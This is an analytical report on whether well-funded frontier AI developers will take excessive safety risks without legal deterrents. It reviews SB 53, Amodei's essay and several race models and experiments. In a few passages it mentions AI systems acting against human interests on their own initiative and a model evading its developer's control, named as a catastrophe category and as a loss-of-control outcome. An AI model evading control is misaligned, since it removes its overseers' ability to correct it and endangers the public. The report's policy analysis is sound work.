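# Whether well-funded developers will build unsafe AI without legal deterrents, and how strong a deterrent must be

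## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Training one costs so much that only a few companies, and perhaps a few states, can attempt it. Those that do are called frontier developers. Much of AI policy depends on whether the public can let these developers decide how much safety work to do before they build or release a model. One answer is that it cannot, because without enforceable law, the developers who can afford to build frontier AI will build it unsafely. Anyone who gives that answer also has to say how severe the penalties would need to be, and how reliably they would need to be imposed, to change what developers do.

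Some people who make this argument run frontier AI developers. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses the danger that AI systems will act against human interests on their own initiative, and says of it, "I believe the only solution is legislation". He argues that good practice at some companies does not protect anyone from the others, and that commercial competition will make it increasingly hard for any of them to concentrate on the problem.

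The argument concerns few organisations because of the sums involved. According to *Leading AI companies*, a page kept by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI counts five companies at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

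Following the leaders is cheaper than leading, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it went on the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went on finding out what works. A competitor who learns that from the leaders could get similar results for much less, so more organisations can afford a nearly-frontier model than the headline figures suggest.

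### Three meanings of "unsafe"

California's legislators wrote the definition of catastrophe that other states have since copied. It stands in Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025; the full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

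- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislators excluded risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. New York replaced its own term with California's when it amended its RAISE Act, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed with wording that another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, calls "virtually identical" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

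This definition is fairly easy to apply after a disaster, when someone can count the casualties. It is harder to apply beforehand, because it gives no figure for how probable the harm must be before the risk is "material". It also excludes damage that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total. Posing a catastrophic risk does not make a model illegal. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that California's law is mainly about transparency, carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and creates no new liability for harm.

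A model can also be called unsafe when its developer falls below its own published standard. California requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. This definition is useful because outsiders can compare a developer's conduct with its framework. But each developer writes its own, so a company with a strict framework can fail this test while running less risk than any of its rivals, including those that pass by doing very little under a lax one. A developer that sees a breach coming may also be able to amend its framework, so long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

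In this report, "unsafe AI" means AI that a developer builds or releases at a higher risk of grave harm than the public would accept if it knew the risk and had to bear the downsides of caution, such as delayed medicines or more expensive services. The argument for deterrents needs a standard that neither the developer nor the wording of a statute determines. The definition includes both conditions because people may accept far too much risk if they don't know about it, and may refuse to accept any if caution has no downsides for them.

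The drawback of this meaning is that the public's limit has to be inferred, for instance from the risks people tolerate in aviation or nuclear power. Reasonable people will infer different numbers, and I don't expect that dispute to go away. The other two meanings are easier to measure, but only because they leave out the main concern, which is the gap between the risk a developer will accept and the risk acceptable to everyone exposed to it.

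### What counts as a legal deterrent

A legal deterrent is a penalty, such as a fine or prison term, that the law threatens in order to discourage an act. A deterred developer can still break the law but decides not to, because the penalty, weighted by the chance of receiving it, exceeds the gain.

Physical prevention limits what a developer is able to do, as when a government keeps advanced chips away from it, and does not depend on persuasion. Compensation is meant to make victims whole after the harm. Damages can also deter, but only if the developer expects to pay them and plans accordingly. If a public fund paid the victims, they would be just as well off, but the payment would not deter the developer. Reputation can change a developer's choices too, but the punishment comes from customers, staff and investors who leave, and no court has to be involved.

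A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that carries no legal penalty of its own. Legislators can strengthen such a promise by attaching a penalty. For example, before California's law took effect, a large developer's published promise to test its models in a certain way was a voluntary commitment. If that promise is now in the framework the law requires, the company can face a civil penalty for breaking it.

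Not every law about AI is a deterrent. The "legislation" Amodei has in mind includes laws that would encourage safety research, and a research grant carries no penalty. Transparency rules are a mixed case because the state punishes a company for failing to publish, but most of the pressure to build more safely has to come from the people who read what the company publishes.

### How much the claim asserts

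"Well-funded developers will build unsafe AI" could mean that at least one of them will, that most of them will, or that all of them will take more risk than they would with legal deterrents in place. People switch between these meanings, though each needs quite different evidence.

In a hypothetical case, the public would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that any given model causes a grave disaster, and five developers release one model each. Under a good law, each developer would run a risk of 1 in 5,000. Without the law, they all cut corners and run a risk of 1 in 2,000. Each developer is then taking two and a half times the risk it would have taken under the law, but none has built unsafe AI, because the risk is still below the public's limit. A study showing that companies test less thoroughly where no law obliges them to would therefore support the claim that developers take more risk without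 a law, but it wouldn't show whether most of them, or any, had crossed the public's limit. Showing that requires an estimate of the absolute risk, which is much harder to get.

Now suppose one of the five turns reckless and runs a risk of 3 in 1,000. "At least one" has become true and "most" is still false. That single company also accounts for about three fifths of the total danger, which is why the weakest-sounding version of the claim may be the one that matters for policy. It is also the most likely to be true. If each of five developers had a one-in-five chance of being reckless, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was reckless would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The chance that three or more were would be about 6%. (Real developers copy each other, in caution as well as in haste, and that would bring the two figures closer together.)

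Amodei relies on the "at least one" version of the claim. He writes that "not all AI companies" follow good practice and that "the worst ones can still be a danger to everyone", which could be true even if most companies behave well.

### The argument in four premises

The case for the claim goes roughly like this:

1. Arriving first with a more capable model brings a large gain.
2. Safety costs time or money.
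3. The developer bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong.
4. Nothing except law closes the resulting gap between the developer's interest and the public's.

Therefore, without law, developers will build AI at a higher risk than the public would accept.

Another invented example shows how the first three premises combine. A safety measure would cost a developer $200 million, including the business it would lose to a faster rival during the delay. The measure would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, so it is worth $1 billion to society. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss from the disaster, the measure is worth only $100 million to the developer, and a developer that counts only its own money will skip it.

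In symbols, let H be the harm, Δp the amount by which the measure lowers its probability, s the share of the harm that falls on the developer, and C what the measure costs. A purely self-interested developer skips a measure that society would want whenever

s·Δp·H < C < Δp·H.

The externality is (1 − s)·H, the part of the harm that falls on other people. A bigger prize for arriving first raises C, because the developer loses more by delaying. A smaller share s lowers the value of C at which the developer gives up on safety.

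Amodei gives a real example. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block output that could help someone make a biological weapon. In some models, they account for close to 5% of the cost of serving users. Some other companies run them and some do not, and when he wrote, no company was required to keep them. He worries about a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting even though all would be better off if nobody did. He calls this a "classic negative externalities problem" that no company can solve alone.

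I find the example convincing support for premises 2 and 3, but it fits premise 4 poorly, because Anthropic pays for the classifiers and, by Amodei's account, no law made it do so. He adds that industry standards and outside evaluation may help, and that defence "may require government action", which is a much weaker claim than "the only solution".

The other premises are also too broad. Enormous spending shows that developers expect a large gain from frontier AI, but not how much of that gain depends on being first. Amodei grants that learning to steer models has some commercial benefit, so premise 2 can only apply to safety work beyond the point where it pays for itself. Even then, the first three premises only establish that developers will do less safety work than society would want. Whether developers exceed the public's limit depends on the size of that gap, which can't be determined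 by reasoning about incentives.

### Who holds the claim and who rejects it

The economist James Miller reasoned this way in 2012, before most of today's frontier developers existed. He argued that the more developers there were, the more risk they would all take, since each would think that somebody else would take the risk first. California's legislators make a narrower claim in the findings of Senate Bill 53. They acknowledge that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but say that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This is an argument for compulsory disclosure, and it doesn't depend on anyone building unsafe AI.

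Amodei rejects the idea that disaster is the default outcome, warns that regulation often backfires, and wants to begin with transparency rules and tighten them only as evidence of danger emerges. He also doubts that law could stop the technology altogether. In a passage that Lockwood quotes in published notes on the essay, he calls the idea of stopping it "fundamentally untenable", because if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". As the head of a company, he has something to gain from rules that bind its competitors, which is a reason to judge his argument by the mechanism it describes rather than by his standing.

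People reject the claim for different reasons. Some deny that there is much danger. Amodei says that many of the companies a law would bind do not believe AI could become this kind of threat, and if they are right, there is little need for a deterrent. Others take the danger seriously but prefer a different policy. The law professor John McGinnis argued in 2010 that governments should fund research into safe AI and leave AI development unregulated.

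Other objections are to particular bills. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 as too burdensome for developers, and signed Senate Bill 53 a year later. A committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025) lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of the later bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it. These groups do not necessarily think developers will behave well without a law. A trade association can believe that some law is necessary and still dislike this one, or want Congress to pass it instead of the state.

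The objection that engages with the argument accepts premises 1 to 3 and denies premise 4. On this view, a frontier developer will hold back without any new threat because it already has so much to lose from a disaster. It could lose customers, staff and investors, and be sued under existing laws.

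## Why competition rewards taking risks with safety

The first three premises concern the prize for arriving first, the cost of safety and the harm that falls on others. They need a separate test because the further a developer's interests are from the public's, the stronger a legal deterrent must be. Most of the tests come from game theory. An economist writes down what each developer stands to gain and lose, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. Such a model can show whether the premises lead to the conclusion and which premise matters most, but it can't show what real companies do.

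### A race in which precautions cost ground

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

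A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a small amount ε.

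- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s·e, so the cut gains it ε·s·e/µ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and a win is now riskier by ε, so the cut costs it ε/n.

The team keeps cutting safety as long as the gain is larger than the loss. It stops at s = µ/(en), or doesn't cut at all if µ is at least en. When µ is below en, the probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams (n) and with enmity (e). It falls as µ grows, because when µ is large, skill decides the race and skimping on precautions gains little.

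Armstrong and his co-authors derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
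| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities does harm because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners on safety. When every team's capability is public, how careful the leader is depends only on its lead over the second team, so close races are more dangerous.

The pattern has exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When skill and enmity both matter little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

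The model depends little on premise 3. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0, including the team that causes it. The race is still dangerous. But nobody has measured µ or e for real developers, and the model leaves out customers, courts and employees. It supports the direction of the argument but doesn't indicate the size of the effect.

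### The hazard externality and the contest for the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models such a race with illustrative numbers. The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A slower lab has more safety knowledge by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level, which offsets part of the reduction in danger.

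A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

Gan's argument uses three ideas:

- The **value of a month** is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole takeoff period. (A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant.) At a value of 1%, a month of delay takes 0.01 off H.
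- The **hazard externality** arises because one lab's speed endangers three businesses, and that lab counts only the danger to its own. This is narrower than the externality in the first section, since Gan leaves harm to the public out entirely.
- The **contest** is the pull of the prize. A lab that gets ahead takes its better odds from its rivals, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the lead.

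If the labs could decide together, their only reason to hurry would be that money is worth more sooner, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. They would keep slowing down until another month of delay reduced the hazard by less than that. A lab deciding alone stops slowing down much earlier, at the point where

V = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π.

V is the value of a month, N is the number of labs, and r is the discount rate of 0.25%. The last term represents the contest between labs, where κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, each lab counts only a third of the danger and needs three times the benefit before it will wait, so the hazard externality raises r to N·r, or 0.75%. The contest adds 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. A racing lab will therefore refuse a month's delay unless the delay does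 33 times as much good as the labs would require if they chose together.

| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule limits all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay them by 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

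More safety research alone closes only part of the gap. If every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing to safety, racing labs would put the rest into capability research, and the risk would still be 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed to this requirement would lower the risk to 4.1%.

None of these figures is an estimate of what will happen. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, then solved for how strong the contest between them would have to be to make them do so. The 7.5% follows from that assumption, so it isn't evidence that real labs face competitive pressure of that size.

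The share of the added risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. But if each lab first has to count all the danger its own research adds, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. In this model, a law that made labs pay for the danger they create would greatly reduce the risk even if the prize stayed as attractive.

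In some plausible cases, no strength of contest makes the model's labs choose the 50% that Gan assumed. This happens if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. When the risk is low, discounting and the hazard externality push labs above 50% even without a prize. When the takeoff is short and the contest keeps its original strength, they go to the maximum of 95%.

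The low-risk case matters because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites put the median risk at only 5 to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the model's risk figure should be higher. Still, Gan's account of why labs race is not reliable if the risk is about 10%. The model fits at a full-speed risk of 25%, and a common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%.

The model probably makes the race look worse than it is, because its labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. Real labs would lose income when they move computing from customers to research. The common rule is also extreme, since spending 0.06% of computing on capability research is close to a halt. The calculation also includes no foreign rival who might carry on. The case with a 12-month limit is a better guide to what a government might attempt, and it leaves a 47% risk.

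### What one lab can achieve by holding back

A common rule is hard to get, but one responsible lab might still set an example. Gan tested this by holding one lab at the 0.06% level and letting the other two respond as they liked. The others slowed from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the same limit achieves when it binds all three.

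Even this improvement comes mostly from the careful lab's own absence from the race. Removing nearly all of its third of the hazard would have lowered the risk to about 61% even if the rivals hadn't slowed down at all. The rivals' slowing down in response accounts for the remaining four points or so. They slow down only a little because they are still racing each other, and each still considers only its own losses.

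Milder restraint by one lab achieves only a slightly larger share of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If one lab limits itself to 10%, the risk falls to 68%. A common rule at 10% would lower it to 52%, so the lab acting alone achieves about 30% of the improvement. In some versions of the model, restraint can backfire, because rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up when the prize is small compared with the value of the labs' ordinary business.

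A pledge by all three labs to slow down together would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it. In the model, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 does not slow the race either, since it sets no limit on speed. Complete openness does slow the race, because if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so this result is more useful for understanding the mechanism than as a policy.

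These results support Amodei's point that good practice at some companies does not protect anyone from the others. They support only a rule that binds every lab, not AI legislation in general. A law that required safety audits but did not limit how fast labs develop AI would not change the competition between them.

### More developers, and races nobody wants to win

The number of competitors matters in Gan's model too. Two labs spend 11% of their computing on capability research and run a 53% risk, while four spend 95% and run an 81% risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

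They also found that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The summary gives this as a reason some AI leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

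Restricting access to computing could backfire, because when there are few firms in the market, giving each of them more resources can lower the risk. The summary also says that rivals should slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment to caution. Gan's large cuts have an effect in the same direction, but it is small.

Whether fear of disaster restrains a firm depends largely on whether the firm can escape the disaster by staying out of the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hits all players whether or not they deploy, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and making it worse doesn't slow the race. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk is high compared with profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh also find that firms won't race forever when the risk is high.

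In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied a less catastrophic case, in which two firms choose between releasing a product now and testing it first. A firm whose product proves unsafe pays for part of the harm. If the advantage of being first is large enough, both may release too early. As the product becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms instead wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's release. At still higher risk, neither releases early.

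This seems the better guide to disasters that only just meet California's definition of catastrophe. Such a disaster could ruin the company responsible and leave its rivals standing, so a company protects itself by being careful, though it wouldn't pay for all the damage it caused. The bleaker models fit better for a loss of control that ends everyone's business, because a company can't avoid that loss through its own good behavior. Premise 3 therefore works differently for these two kinds of harm.

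### People playing the race

All of these models assume that players calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each player ran a company in a simple race against one other player. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid more, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

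The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The pay-offs made mutual caution attractive but hard to sustain. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe could expect 59 units each. If both always chose unsafe, they could each expect 27 units with a maximum risk of 60%, and 7 with a maximum of 90%. But a player whose rival always chose safe could take the whole prize by choosing unsafe just once, and could expect about 103 units from doing so when the maximum risk was 60%.

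From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible, at about 0.03 standard deviations. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

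The 10% group did differ from the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group after seeing how people had behaved in the first two. Also, 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other traits, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

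Fernández Domingos and Han stress that their main findings came from exploratory analysis. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about twice as high after a rival had chosen it (1.8 to 2.4 times, depending on the regression). In the type of regression they had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own starting tendency, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

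The effect in the paper's title is even weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This result is just significant (p = 0.048) when the regression includes the player's first-round choice, but not otherwise (p = 0.113).

So the experiment offers modest evidence that people match a rival's recklessness, and weaker evidence that being behind makes them reckless. It had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, not outsiders, so the experiment didn't test premise 3. For anyone designing penalties, the most interesting result may be that, contrary to the prediction, raising the maximum chance of losing everything from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, at least among strangers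 playing for £2.

### When safety work helps the product

Some safety work does not slow developers down, although the models mostly represent safety as a delay. An AI system that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, and a developer that catches faults early spends less time repairing them. This objection weakens premise 2, the claim that safety takes time or money.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to improve a model's behaviour by adding synthetic text to its ordinary training data. The method needs no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general capabilities, so developers have little reason to skip it.

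Competition can also push firms to invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company provides an AI model and several competing businesses build services on it. A business whose service has fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so the businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. Frontier developers are in the provider's position, so the finding of higher safety spending mostly applies to their customers. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks.

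Safety can also reduce revenue without slowing development. In the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) took the extra computing for safety from customers and left capability research unchanged. Every new capability arrived on its original date, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%. Customers lost 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. A lab that did this wouldn't fall behind in the race, but it would give up revenue, which a company with investors to satisfy may find no more acceptable.

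Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also advance capability, and that the two are hard to tell apart. Work that makes a model both safer and more capable can bring the next, more dangerous model closer. In Gan's model of the race, labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive, even if that research improves only safety, and the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

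Premise 2 therefore applies more narrowly, to precautions that go beyond what customers will pay for, such as Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons. It applies most clearly to delaying a release. A developer that holds back a finished model for three more months of testing may find faults its customers would have noticed, but it earns nothing from that model in the meantime, and a rival may release one first.

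## Whether self-interest restrains developers without a law

Premise 4 is that nothing except law closes the gap between a developer's interest and the public's. The strongest objection is that a disaster would also destroy the developer's own business. If developers fear that enough, and each can count on its rivals to fear it too, they might all slow down without any legal threat. Some say they would like to. *Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

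### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out when two firms would hold back if they cared only about profit and no government intervened. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the hazard stays level or rises as that firm gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, which is the only harm the firms care about.

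A firm that develops at full speed raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, meaning both develop at full speed, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, they advance at speed g, level with the safety threshold, and run no risk.

The simplest case is a hazard λ that is the same at any distance above the threshold. Racing then gives both firms (1 − g)(α − β) more growth a year than pacing, but exposes them to a yearly hazard of λ. Joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when

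λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If safety work advances at half of full speed and joint growth raises profits by 10% a year, racing adds 5 percentage points of growth. Pacing is therefore more profitable once the hazard exceeds 5% a year.

The firms may still race when the hazard is above 5%, because neither can choose joint pacing alone. If they are level and only one slows down, the danger stays the same, since the other firm's models determine it. A firm that is slightly ahead can keep both firms safe until the rival catches up by dropping to speed g at the threshold. But it gives up (1 − g)α of growth, the full return on its own progress, while the rival keeps gaining on it. Against a rival that always races, slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. If α is 30% and β is 20%, which gives the same joint growth of 10%, this second cutoff is 15% a year.

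| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms do | Chance of disaster within ten years if they race |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | They race, and lasting restraint can't hold | Under 39% |
| 5% to 15% a year | They race or pace, depending on what each expects | 39% to 78% |
| Above 15% a year | They pace, and endless racing can't hold | Over 78% |

In the top row, where the hazard is 4% a year, two well-informed firms race even though they face a one-in-three chance of disaster within a decade.

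In the middle row, the decision can be very close. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, two firms that are level would each get 0.40 times their current rate of profit from pacing and 0.345 times from racing. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that is committed to racing gets 0.345 if it races immediately and only 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then speeds up again, so it races.

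Faster safety work favours restraint, because pacing firms can then grow faster too. With g at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example fall to 1% and 3%. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances. Faster profit growth discourages restraint, and doubling α and β doubles both cutoffs. This is worrying for a booming industry, though the model can't represent a real boom because it assumes that growth continues forever at a rate below firms' discount rate.

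Models already above the threshold keep creating risk during a pause, so if safety starts too far behind, the firms prefer to race forever. A developer whose models are far ahead of safety therefore has less reason to stop than one that has just crossed the threshold.

### Secrecy and trust

A threat can sustain pacing in the middle range. Each firm keeps to speed g because the other would respond to any departure by racing permanently. This works much like a legal penalty, except that the rival imposes it. The threat deters less if a firm can hide what it is doing.

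To study this, Fudenberg and Koh added a lag between when a firm develops a model internally and when it deploys the model, which is when its rival first sees it. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead for the whole lag before its rival responds, and it then keeps that lead. In the middle range of hazard, firms can keep pacing only if the lag is below a maximum. With the growth rates used above and a discount rate of 15%, their formula gives a maximum of about six months at a hazard of 5.5% a year, one year at 6% and three years at 8%. Above the second cutoff, firms can keep pacing however long the lag is. But the lag also makes joint racing possible at every level of hazard, because neither firm can see the other slow down in time.

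Firms could therefore benefit from letting an outsider report on their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an evaluator inside the company, such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

Transparency has more mixed effects in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If a firm strongly suspects that its rival would never stop, whatever the danger, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the suspicion is moderate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. Speeding up detection can then make matters worse at first, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it knows. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

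Both models have only two firms. Trust is harder to establish among five firms, because it is more likely that at least one would never stop.

### What customers will pay for

Customers can also push a developer towards safety, even if rivals don't trust each other. Tsoy gives the example of several travel agencies that use one provider's AI model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers, so each agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. The provider invests in safety to earn those higher fees, even if nobody blames it for the mistakes.

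The provider has more incentive to do safety training when there are more agencies, because one round improves the model for all of them, but bargaining over fees limits its share of the benefit. If the agencies pay by subscription and the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider keeps half of what its safety work is worth to them. In that case, if the agencies also do some safety training of their own and the usefulness of the provider's data grows with the square root of the amount, the provider collects only about a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry.

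The agencies would collectively gain by paying the provider to do more safety work, but because they negotiate separately, they don't. They make up the shortfall with their own training, so their chatbots are just as safe but the total cost is higher. If only the provider does safety work, its underinvestment can make the chatbots less safe.

The gap between the market level of investment and the socially ideal level is probably wider than this comparison suggests. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds profits to consumers' gains from the products but leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Including that harm, as an appendix does, raises the ideal level of investment if safety training can prevent most of it. Neither version includes harm to people outside the market, such as the victims of a biological weapon.

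The model also doesn't show what customers would achieve without law. The accident costs that motivate the agencies include both regulatory penalties and lost reputation, and Tsoy doesn't separate them. The analysis of safety rules assumes that audits backed by "sufficiently large fines" enforce the rules perfectly, so it can't be used to determine how large the fines should be. Higher fines for accidents increase safety investment in the model, but they also reduce profits, and a very strict rule could drive the provider out of the market.

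### Whether racing serves the racer

The arguments so far accept that a developer gains by going faster, at least when the danger is low. Katja Grace (2022) questions this in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She begins with an ordinary arms race in which weapons cost 1 unit, and a player who builds them while the other doesn't takes the other's 10 units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

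She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, so that both players lose their 10 units. At a 50% chance of disaster, a player who builds alone can expect to lose 1 unit, so it is better to hold back if the other player does. But a player who holds back while the other builds loses 10 units, compared with 6 for joining in. Each player does best by copying the other. Her rules give these results for other levels of danger:

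| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Gain from building if the rival holds back | Gain from building if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 8 |
| 50% | −1 | 4 |
| 95% | −10 | −0.5 |

Building is always better when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and holding back is always better when it is above 90%. Between those values, players copy each other. Fudenberg and Koh's model produces the same pattern, but this result comes from much simpler assumptions.

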